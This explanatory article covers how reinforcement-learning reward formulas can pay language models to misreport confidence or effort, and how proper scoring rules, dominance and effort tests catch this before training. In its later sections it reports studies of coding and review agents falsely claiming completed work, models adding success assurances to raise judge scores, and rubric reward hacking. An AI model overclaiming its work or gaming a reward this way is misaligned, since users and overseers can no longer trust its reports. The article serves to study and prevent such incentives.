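# Checking reward formulas for incentives to misreport before training a model

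## How a reward formula can pay a model to misreport

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and gradually shifting it towards those that score highly. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The written rule that produces the score is the reward formula. Some formulas reward, directly or by accident, what a model states about its own answer or work, such as how confident it is, whether it has doubts, or which steps it carried out. If a false statement of this kind scores higher than a true one, training pushes the model towards the false one. Developers can often spot this before training by working through the formula on paper.

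### From score to behaviour

Training runs in a loop. The model gets a question and writes one or more answers, picking each word partly at random, so two attempts usually differ. The reward formula gives each answer a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal values that determine which word is likely to come next, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on these methods, contrasts this procedure with ordinary fine-tuning, where the model imitates specific texts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only which whole responses are better. Because nobody has to write the high-scoring responses in advance, training can reinforce a habit that nobody intended.

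Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the adjustment. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes it as sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. After a normalization step, which can cause separate problems, GRPO makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

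### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of reward is an answer key. For math problems, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use human preferences instead. The RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number R instead of text. Training it raises σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) for each pair, where σ is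 the logistic function, which turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Only part of such a reward is a written rule. The rest is in learned parameters, so developers have to probe it with test cases to find out what it rewards.

The third source is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a second language model, the judge, grades each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions, where a good answer has many aspects and matching it against an answer key reveals little about its quality. The paper's best variant improved results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by up to 31% over judges that gave one overall grade. In the simplest formula, given in *RubricArmor* (2026), each of m equally weighted criteria is marked 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the sum of the marks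 divided by m. An answer that passes seven of ten criteria earns 0.7. Other designs weight the criteria unequally.

### Belief, report and expected reward

All these formulas can be examined using the same three terms. A model's *belief*, written p, is the probability supported by its own information. Its *report* is whatever it states that the formula can reward, such as a confidence number, an "I don't know" or a claim to have done a step. *Expected reward* is the average reward the report would earn over many cases with the same belief. The formula doesn't use p, only the report and, where there is an answer key, whether the answer was right.

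If a reward formula gives 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, a model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected reward of 0.6. Adding "I am 60% sure" or "I am certain" doesn't change that. Declining to answer counts as a miss and earns 0, so even a model that is only 5% sure has a higher expected reward, 0.05, if it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the formula giving the same reward for a lucky guess as for a confident correct answer, and treating abstaining as an error.

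Now suppose the scorer also adds 0.1 for a confident tone. Claiming certainty then scores 0.7 and the honest statement 0.6, so the formula rewards misreporting.

Damani and colleagues propose a different addition. The model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the formula subtracts the squared difference between c and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's probability of being right is p = 0.6. If it states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. Stating the true probability earns the highest average reward at every value of p, a property statisticians call properness.

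| Report at a belief of 60% | Answer key alone | Answer key plus 0.1 for sounding certain | Answer key minus squared confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am 60% sure" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "I am certain" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" (stated confidence 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, since training compares answers under one formula at a time.

The middle column is invented, but real reward models behave somewhat like it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from a standard test set for reward models and compared copies of each that differed only in an attached confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. Language models also stated high confidence after RLHF. On a set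 of commonsense questions, their confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, while the same models' scores before RLHF were more spread out.

The pattern is a little different when confidence is expressed in words rather than numbers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. The human annotators in the same work were likewise biased against hedging and had no preference for certainty itself.

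### Why intent does not enter

Here, "honest" and "misreport" don't imply that the model knows the truth and chooses whether to hide it. The analysis compares the rewards for different reports at a given p, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring report more likely whether or not anything in the model resembles a wish to deceive. A model could drift into stating 95% for everything simply because those answers kept scoring slightly higher than nearby ones.

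This argument assumes that a model's information can differ from its statements, and there is evidence that it can. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruct-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions) with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Yet simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the models had information that their stated confidence left out, though 0.6 is not far above chance and the models were small. The p in the worked example is an idealized version of this less precise information.

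### Misreported effort

A model's statements of confidence or doubt describe what it believes. Other reports describe what it did, such as reading every file, running the tests, or checking the result by another method. A model can also imply that it worked carefully by making an answer look thorough when it hasn't done the work. Evaluators can test stated confidence against outcomes over many questions. To confirm that a model performed a check it claims, they need a record of its actions, because the answer can be correct even if the model skipped the check.

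A rubric can reward a model for claiming work it didn't do. Suppose one of ten equally weighted criteria is "confirms the result by a second method", and the judge sees only the finished text. The model can then earn 0.1 by writing "I confirmed this by a second method", whether or not it did. A real check might also reveal an error that the model would have to mention or fix, so making the claim without checking can be easier.

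Two studies from late 2026 show how often false claims about work occur in practice. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit within each model's reading capacity, then compared the final responses with the logs. The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The study counts a claim as false when it is inconsistent with the agent's log, so this measure again requires no judgement about intent. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

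In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports sampled from developers' everyday conversations with coding agents and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database's setup, but its code discarded every command, and the user discovered this only by restarting the server.

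Neither study varied the reward formula, so neither can establish that rewards caused the habit. But Yang and colleagues suggest a mechanism. They write that an evaluator that credits stated success without checking the records "rewards the report rather than the work". They cite a training run in which a model that simulated software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output, and its scores from the judge rose while its accuracy did not improve.

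### Measuring the damage: calibration

For reports of belief, the standard measure is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the answers to which it attaches a confidence of 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the gap. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

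ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers and gets 60 right, then states 50% confidence in each of another hundred and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages them, is 0.15, where 0 is perfect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECEs above 0.3 for every base model it tested on mathematical problems, mostly because the models were overconfident. It also found that training against an answer key made the overconfidence worse.

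*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a proposed fix works. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer gets a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers to trust. The paper also names a cause of overconfidence that has little to do with the reward: instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

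Outsiders can rarely check any of this from published figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Checking before training

Arithmetic like that in the table takes minutes, while a training run can take weeks. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented model, used 200 graphics processors for four weeks, according to the RLHF Book. A bad run can also look like a good one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from such training, describes a run whose reward added points for correctness to separate points for good behaviour. At step 1302 the reward was still climbing while accuracy fell, and only accuracy on held-out questions revealed the problem. The flaw was visible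 in the formula from the start, because the model could earn the behaviour points without a right answer. Changing the weights on the two kinds of points would have moved the loophole elsewhere.

Once a habit has set in, finding its origin is slow. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an AI agent that searches a model's outputs for the point in training when a shortcut first appeared. The agent succeeded in three cases, mostly with shortcuts that left visible traces such as a recurring word or template. Comparing only the start and end of training can reveal that a shortcut exists, but makes it easy to mistake when the habit became obvious for when it began.

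OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the difficulty of removing a small, harmless habit from the company's models, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but found the cause only some months later, after another model release. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures, and the habit had meanwhile spread to conversations without that personality. OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit. Reading the formula would probably not have revealed the problem, because the preference came from how the scorer reacted to particular words.

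Judges can introduce the same kind of hidden error. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical and scientific rubrics under five judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. A criterion that looks sound may reward bluffing under a lenient judge but not under a strict one.

A misreport that would raise the reward does not always appear in training, and the algorithm can reinforce only what the model writes. If none of the sampled answers contains a false claim of a check, none receives the extra tenth of a point for one, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same score. The arithmetic shows the direction in which a formula pushes a model, but how far and how soon the model moves depends on what it tries.

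## The tests: properness, dominance, truthfulness and effort

A comparison at one belief, such as the 60% case, can show that a formula rewards misreporting, but ruling that out requires checking that an honest report earns the highest expected reward at every belief. Statisticians and economists developed ways to check this for weather forecasts, psychology experiments and auctions decades before language models existed.

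### Properness

Suppose a model gives an answer with a confidence c, and the formula pays f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use this set-up to study rewards for language models. At belief p, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

The test is to find, for each p, the values of c that maximize E(c, p). The formula is proper if c = p is always a best choice, and strictly proper if it is always the only one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the terms the same way for forecasts of any kind of event. Scoring with an answer key alone gives f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0, which is proper only because E(c, p) is the same for every c.

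The linear rule fails the test. It gives a reward of 1 − |c − a|, where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 70% confident gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 70%, but 0.70 if it reports 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming and collecting beliefs under practical constraints, uses the same rule as an example of a poor way to pay a meteorologist. A meteorologist paid this way would maximize their expected pay by forecasting 100% whenever they think rain is more likely than not, and 0% whenever they think it is less likely.

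Squaring the distance fixes the rule. The Brier score, from 1950, is −(c − a)², which gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The logarithmic score, from 1952, gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Many papers reverse the signs and treat both scores as penalties to minimize.

| Stated confidence at a belief of 70% | Linear rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
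|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The negative numbers do no harm, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of the reports unchanged.

Calculus can replace the search over c. The slope of the expected reward as c changes is p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c), and it has to be zero at c = p. That happens at every p if

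f′(c) = (1 − c) w(c) and g′(c) = −c w(c)

for some function w that is never negative. The slope then simplifies to w(c)(p − c), so the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards. Tan and colleagues state an equivalent condition, together with a separate best-effort condition, which ensures that a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose.

The test is to divide f′(c) by 1 − c and −g′(c) by c, then compare the results. For the Brier score, both are 2. For the logarithmic score, both are 1/(c(1 − c)). For the linear rule, they are 1/(1 − c) and 1/c, which agree only at c = 0.5. The test can also show that an odd-looking formula is proper. For example, Tan and colleagues test one that gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Both divisions give 1/(1 − c), so it is strictly proper.

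### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The expected reward for a fixed report c, plotted against the belief p, is a straight line from g(c) at p = 0 to f(c) at p = 1. Each report has its own line, and the best report at any belief is the one whose line is highest there. These highest points form a convex curve, one that bends only upwards. The formula is proper exactly when the line for each report c touches this curve at p = c.

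This gives a recipe for building proper rules. Take any convex curve G and use its tangent lines:

f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c) G′(c)

g(c) = G(c) − c G′(c)

G(p) is then the average reward for reporting honestly at belief p. The Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, this curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4, so the recipe gives −0.09 = −(0.3)² for a right answer and −0.49 = −(0.7)² for a wrong one.

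Every proper rule arises in this way, subject to technical conditions on infinite rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result to McCarthy, who characterized the rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and credits Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version in 2007. Savage used proper scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

A formula can reward misreporting even when the expected reward for honesty is a convex function of the model's belief p. Under the linear rule, an honest model expects to earn p² + (1 − p)², which is convex. At p = 0.7 this curve has slope 0.8, but the line showing the expected reward for reporting 0.7 at each p has slope f(0.7) − g(0.7) = 0.4. The line therefore crosses the curve at 0.7 instead of being tangent to it, and a model that believes 0.7 can earn more by reporting a different number.

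### What properness leaves open

Every convex curve gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many, and they penalize the same misreport differently. Under the Brier score, stating c at belief p lowers the expected score by (c − p)², so exaggerating by nine percentage points lowers it by 0.0081 anywhere on the scale. Under the logarithmic score, stating 59% at a belief of 50% lowers the expected score by 0.016, while stating 99% at a belief of 90% lowers it by 0.144, about nine times as much. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the choice between the two as a value judgment, with the logarithmic score suiting a designer who cares most about precision near 0 and 1, and the Brier score suiting one who cares about precision more evenly across the scale.

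Expected reward can also fall faster on one side of the honest report than on the other. With the odd-looking formula above and a belief of 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Tan and colleagues call this an underconfidence bias, since a small understatement loses less reward than an equal overstatement. A model that learned to maximize the reward perfectly would never show this bias, but real training stops short of that, so some understatement may remain.

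Under the logarithmic score, a wrong answer at 100% confidence earns minus infinity, which no training run can use, so developers put a floor under the reward. The floor can make the score improper. Suppose no reward may fall below −1. A model with a belief of 70% then earns −0.3 on average by claiming certainty and −0.55 by being honest, and certainty is the best claim at every belief above 50%. A floor of ln 0.01, about −4.6, leaves the rewards unchanged for reports between 1% and 99%. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), adding up several scores and limiting the total to between zero and a budget can also make the result improper, even when each score is proper.

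### Which quantity a formula elicits

Some reports aren't probabilities. For example, a model might predict the grade a judge will give its work, or how many of its tests will pass. The right check is then to find the report that earns the most reward and see whether it is the quantity the designer wanted.

Suppose a model expects a grade of 10 with probability 0.40, a 7 with probability 0.25 and a 0 with probability 0.35. Three plausible formulas reward three different predictions:

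| Reward for the prediction | Quantity it elicits | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared error | Mean | 5.75 |
| Minus the absolute error | Median | 7 |
| 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | Most likely value | 10 |

None of these is dishonest in itself, but a reader who reads a 10 as the average grade will be badly misled. If the developer says only "predict your grade", the formula determines what the prediction means.

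This also explains why the linear rule fails. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the mean outcome is the probability p, but the median is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below. The linear rule penalizes absolute error, so it elicits the median, a fully confident yes or no, instead of p.

Some quantities can't be elicited by any reward formula. The standard example is variance, a measure of spread. If the same report is best under two beliefs, it is also best under any mixture of them, because the expected reward under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected rewards under the two beliefs. If a formula did elicit variance, a model certain of a grade of 0 and a model certain of a 10 would both do best to report 0. Then 0 would also be a best report for a model that gives each grade an even chance, although the true variance there is 25. *Algorithmic Bayesian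 Epistemology* notes that a formula can instead elicit the mean and the mean of the square separately, and the variance can be computed from them. Here they are 5 and 50, so the variance is 50 − 5² = 25.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, credit Osband (1985) and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) with first posing the general question of which quantities a formula can elicit. They answer it for one kind of error bar, showing that the smallest interval containing a given share of the probability, say 90%, is not elicitable. A developer who wants a model to state the tightest range it is 90% sure of therefore cannot write a reward that always makes exactly that range the single best report.

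### Dominance

Unlike the tests so far, the dominance test doesn't depend on the model's belief. It compares two reports in every case that can affect the reward. If one report gets at least as much reward in every case and more in some, it dominates the other, and the dominated report is never the better choice, whatever the model believes.

The bonus of 0.1 for sounding certain fails because adding "I am certain" raises the reward whether the answer is right (from 1 to 1.1) or wrong (from 0 to 0.1). A designer can test a rubric the same way, by changing one sentence of an answer and checking whether the grade ever falls. If the judge sees only the finished text, falsely claiming "I confirmed this by a second method" adds 0.1 to the grade of a good or bad answer alike.

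The dominance verdict depends on which cases are listed. Suppose the judge sometimes reads the model's log, and then withholds the 0.1 for a false claim and deducts 0.5. The claim now gains 0.1 when the judge doesn't read the log and loses 0.5 when it does, so it no longer dominates. If the judge reads the log a share q of the time, the claim earns 0.1(1 − q) − 0.5q on average, which is positive when q is below one in six. Occasional inspection with a mild penalty may therefore remove the dominance but still leave an incentive to make false claims.

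Passing the dominance test is weak evidence that a rule rewards honesty. Under the linear rule, claiming certainty earns 1 or 0 and stating 70% earns 0.7 or 0.3, so neither report dominates the other. But at a belief of 70%, claiming certainty still earns more on average than the honest report. A strictly proper rule can't have a dominated report strictly between 0 and 1, because each such report is the single best choice at the belief it describes.

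### Truthfulness in mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game to produce a desired result. The participants have private information, such as how much an item is worth to them, and the designer wants rules that lead them to reveal it. A mechanism turns their reports into an allocation, which decides who gets what, and a payment. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if no participant can gain by misreporting.

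Truthfulness has two common versions. In a dominant-strategy mechanism, telling the truth is a best choice whatever the others report, while in the equilibrium version it is a best choice provided the others are truthful too. The difference matters whenever another model's output enters the reward, and the usual schemes for paying experts without an answer key offer only the equilibrium version. When a single model is graded against a fixed answer key, there are no other participants, so the two versions coincide.

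Frongillo and Kash show that one theorem covers both scoring rules and truthful mechanisms. In both, a participant has private information t, and the reward for each report is a straight-line function of t (in several dimensions, a flat plane). The scheme is truthful exactly when those lines are tangent to a convex curve. For a scoring rule, t is the participant's belief. In an auction, t is the bidder's value for the item, and the slope of the curve is the allocation.

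When the report is a single number, the theorem reduces to a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson, which has two conditions. The allocation must never fall as the report rises, and the payment must equal the report times the allocation, minus the area under the allocation curve up to that report, plus a constant. Suppose a bidder gets the item only by reporting a value of at least r. For any winning report t, the formula gives a payment of t − (t − r) = r. The winner pays the threshold rather than its own bid, so exaggerating cannot help. If r is the highest competing bid, this is the second-price auction.

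Confidence rewards fit the same mould. The expected reward p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) equals

p × [f(c) − g(c)] − [−g(c)]

The stake, f(c) − g(c), is the amount by which the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one. It corresponds to the allocation in Myerson's formula, and −g(c) corresponds to the payment. Under both the linear rule and the Brier score, the stake is 2c − 1, which rises with c as required. Myerson's formula then sets the payment at c(2c − 1) − (c² − c) = c², which is the Brier penalty for a wrong answer. The linear rule instead sets it at c − 1, so raising the reported confidence from 70% to 100% increases the payment by only 0.3, rather than the 0.51 that truthful reporting requires.

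A quick first check of any confidence reward is therefore whether the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers ever shrinks as confidence rises. If it does, the formula can't be proper.

### Effort

A formula can reward a model for stating its belief honestly without giving it a reason to form a good one. The effort test compares the reward the model expects to gain from a check with the effort the check takes. For a proper rule with honest-reward curve G, the expected gain is the average of G over the beliefs the model might hold after the check, minus G at its present belief. This gain is never negative because G is convex.

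Suppose a model trained with the Brier score is 50% sure of an answer, and a check would leave it either 90% or 10% sure, with equal chances. Honest reporting has an expected score of −0.25 before the check and −0.09 after either result, so the check gains 0.16. If the developer also deducts 0.02 for every thousand words of reasoning, a check that takes ten thousand words loses 0.20. The formula then gives a higher expected score for skipping the check and honestly reporting 50%, so the model learns to skip it.

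The gain from checking an answer shrinks as the model's confidence rises. A check that settles whether the answer is right raises the expected reward by 0.25 at a belief of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a fixed penalty for length reduces verification first on the answers with the highest confidence. These figures assume that the check changes only the confidence. On a two-choice question, the model can also switch answers if the check shows that its first one is probably wrong. This raises its chance of being right from 50% to 90% and, if the reward also includes a point for correctness, adds another 0.4 to the expected reward.

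In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that gives the strongest incentive to check. They limited scores to between 0 and 1, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the incentive. The best rule has a V-shaped curve with its tip at the belief held before the check. When that belief is 50%, a report above 50% earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, a report below 50% earns the reverse, and a report of exactly 50% earns 0.5 either way. In the example, the check now raises the expected score by 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, two and a half times as much as under the Brier score.

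The rule loses precision because every report above 50%, whether 60% or 99%, earns the same reward. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this with almost no loss. Their rule also requires the designer to know the belief before the check, which varies from question to question. Without that knowledge, the quadratic rule (the Brier score plus 1) is within a constant factor of the best anyone can guarantee, but they prove only a factor of 32, which is a weak bound.

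A reward-maximizing model also produces the V-shaped curve under the linear rule. By always claiming certainty one way or the other, it earns 0.5 before the check and 0.9 after it. The linear rule therefore gives a strong reason to check even though it rewards overclaiming. The Brier score, which rewards honesty, gives a weaker reason to check, so a designer has to run both tests.

Long rubrics can also weaken the incentive for effort. Li and colleagues studied this problem because of classroom peer grading, where a student predicts the marks staff will give on each rubric item. The natural scheme scores each item separately and adds or averages the results. With n items and effort that reveals the true mark on each with probability 1/n, the incentive shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the student instead chooses one item after doing the work and receives a score only for that item, the incentive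 stays roughly constant however long the rubric is.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models effort as a number of coin flips. A forecaster must predict whether a biased coin, with probability p of heads, will land heads, and may first flip it any number of times at a fixed cost per flip. The forecaster stops when one more flip would add less to the expected reward than it costs. When the cost per flip is small, the number of flips is about the square root of p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2 × cost), where G″ measures how sharply the honest-reward curve bends. Under the Brier score, with a nearly fair coin and a cost of 0.0001, the forecaster flips about 50 times.

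They then compare rules after putting them on the same scale, so that a forecaster with perfect knowledge earns the same on average under each rule and one who never flips earns nothing. As the penalty per flip approaches zero, the average error becomes proportional to an index they compute for each rule. The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score, a third common proper rule. The best possible rule reaches 0.253. Switching from the Brier score to the best rule would therefore cut the error by about 9%. Cutting the penalty per flip by a third has about the same effect, because the error also varies with the fourth root of that penalty. Among these familiar rules, the size of a length penalty probably matters more than the choice of rule.

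### Running the tests on a grid

Nobody needs to do the calculus to screen a formula. A short program can try every belief and report in steps of one percentage point. In pseudocode:

```
grid = 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99
E(c, p) = p * f(c) + (1 - p) * g(c)

# Properness: does another report beat honesty?
for p in grid:
    best = the c in grid with the largest E(c, p)
    if E(best, p) > E(p, p) + 0.000001:
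        print p, best, E(best, p) - E(p, p)

# Dominance: is one report better whatever happens?
for x, y in all ordered pairs from grid:
    if f(x) >= f(y) and g(x) >= g(y)
       and (f(x) > f(y) or g(x) > g(y)):
        print x, "dominates", y
```

The grid leaves out 0 and 1 because the logarithmic score is infinite there. The program prints nothing for the Brier and logarithmic scores. For the linear rule, the properness loop prints 96 of the 99 beliefs, and the dominance loop prints nothing. The largest gain is 0.12, near 75%. For an answer key that adds a bonus of 0.1 × c whatever the outcome, the dominance loop prints that every higher confidence beats every lower one.

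The third number in each line of the properness output is the average reward gained by misreporting. A gain of 0.12 on a one-point scale is a much stronger incentive to misreport than a gain of 0.001. For large grids, it is enough to compare each report with its near neighbours. Frongillo and Kash prove that a rule is proper if each report has a higher expected reward than those neighbours under the belief it states. This cuts the comparisons here from 9,702 to 196.

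A model that may state only certain values has to round, and the program should not count that as misreporting. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove that under a version of the Brier score for a fixed list of percentages, a model scores best on average by stating the percentage nearest its belief, such as 67% for a belief of 66.7%. Other rules may favour different rounding. If only multiples of 10% are allowed and the belief is 97%, the Brier score favours 100%, but the logarithmic score favours 90% because 100% risks an infinite loss.

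When a trained reward model or a judge supplies the score, one can still estimate f and g by scoring copies of a response that differ only in the report, as Leng and colleagues did, and treating right and wrong answers separately. Because the estimates come from a sample, small differences may be noise.

### What the tests assume

The calculations average rewards over outcomes, which is a strong assumption for human forecasters because they may dislike risk or value a payment more in one outcome than in another. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that ordinary scoring rules implicitly rule out both possibilities. An algorithm that simply raises average reward satisfies the assumption, but one that rescales rewards before using them may not. The tests also assume that the model has a single belief p. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) treats classical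 scoring rules as a theory of precise forecasts only, so the theory does not cover a model whose information supports nothing more precise than "between 40% and 70%".

Above all, the report must not change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy listed this assumption in his 1956 paper. Most later work leaves it unstated.

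*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. An honest forecast is then one that is still accurate after readers react to it, which the paper calls a fixed point.

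The paper's simulations use a simple linear form of this influence, in which the chance of a run is 0.6 + α(c − 0.6), where c is the published forecast and α is the strength of its influence. The only fixed point is 60%, which earns −0.24 on average under the Brier score. If α is 0.25, the forecast with the highest expected reward is 65%, although the true chance is then about 61%. If α is 0.5, the expected reward is −0.3 + 0.1c, which rises with c, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100%. That forecast earns −0.20 on average, and the run happens 80% of the time. The forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable and then overstating its probability.

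Choosing another rule helps only up to a point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule, a forecast can influence the outcome in some way that makes a dishonest forecast the best one. With two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, a designer can make the error as small as desired, but only by making the stakes vary enormously across the probability scale. With three or more outcomes, the designer can't make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds, in its two-outcome model, that no penalty for detected misreports makes the true probability the best report, except at special values such as 50%.

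The same problem arises with language models when a judge reads the stated confidence before deciding whether the answer is right. If "I am certain" makes a lenient judge more likely to pass the answer, the stated confidence influences the outcome it is scored against, and the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. An easy fix is to remove the confidence statement from the answer before the judge sees it.

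## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Grading only against an answer key, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, fails the dominance test because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model is asked for an obscure chemist's birthday and can either name a date or decline. Naming the right date earns 1, while naming a wrong date or declining earns 0. Naming a date therefore never scores worse than declining, and its expected score is higher whenever the date has any chance of being right.

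Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that some guess always has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" under right-or-wrong grading. The proof covers any question and any belief, where a belief is a set of probabilities over possible answer keys. "I don't know" earns 0 under every key, while each key accepts at least one of the possible answers. The answers' chances of being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has an expected reward above 0. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday can pick any of 365 dates and get an expected reward of about 0.003. The result still holds for a model with web search whenever the search fails to settle the question.

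The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model scores the same whether or not it reports that confidence honestly. Tan and colleagues therefore class the formula as only weakly resistant to gaming.

Fixing one defect can leave the other in place. Under the formula that subtracts the squared confidence error, a model that believes its answer has a 20% chance of being correct gets an expected reward of 0.04 if it answers and honestly states 20%, and 0 if it declines with a stated confidence of 0. The model still does better by guessing, though it now states its confidence honestly. A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess, but it still doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence honestly.

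### Where the guesses come from

Dominance explains why training would reinforce a guess, but not why a model guesses in the first place. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, to pretraining, and shows that a model would produce them even if the text it learned from contained no errors.

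Their proof compares writing with sorting. The sorter receives a mixture of statements, half valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and must tell them apart. Any language model can do this by accepting each statement it would write with probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Each error it accepts adds 1/(2E) to its rate of sorting mistakes, but more than twice that to its rate of false statements, because the model writes that error with probability above 1/E. A second step covers valid statements that the sorter rejects, and relies on the model's probabilities being roughly calibrated, as they usually are after pretraining. Together, the two steps show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

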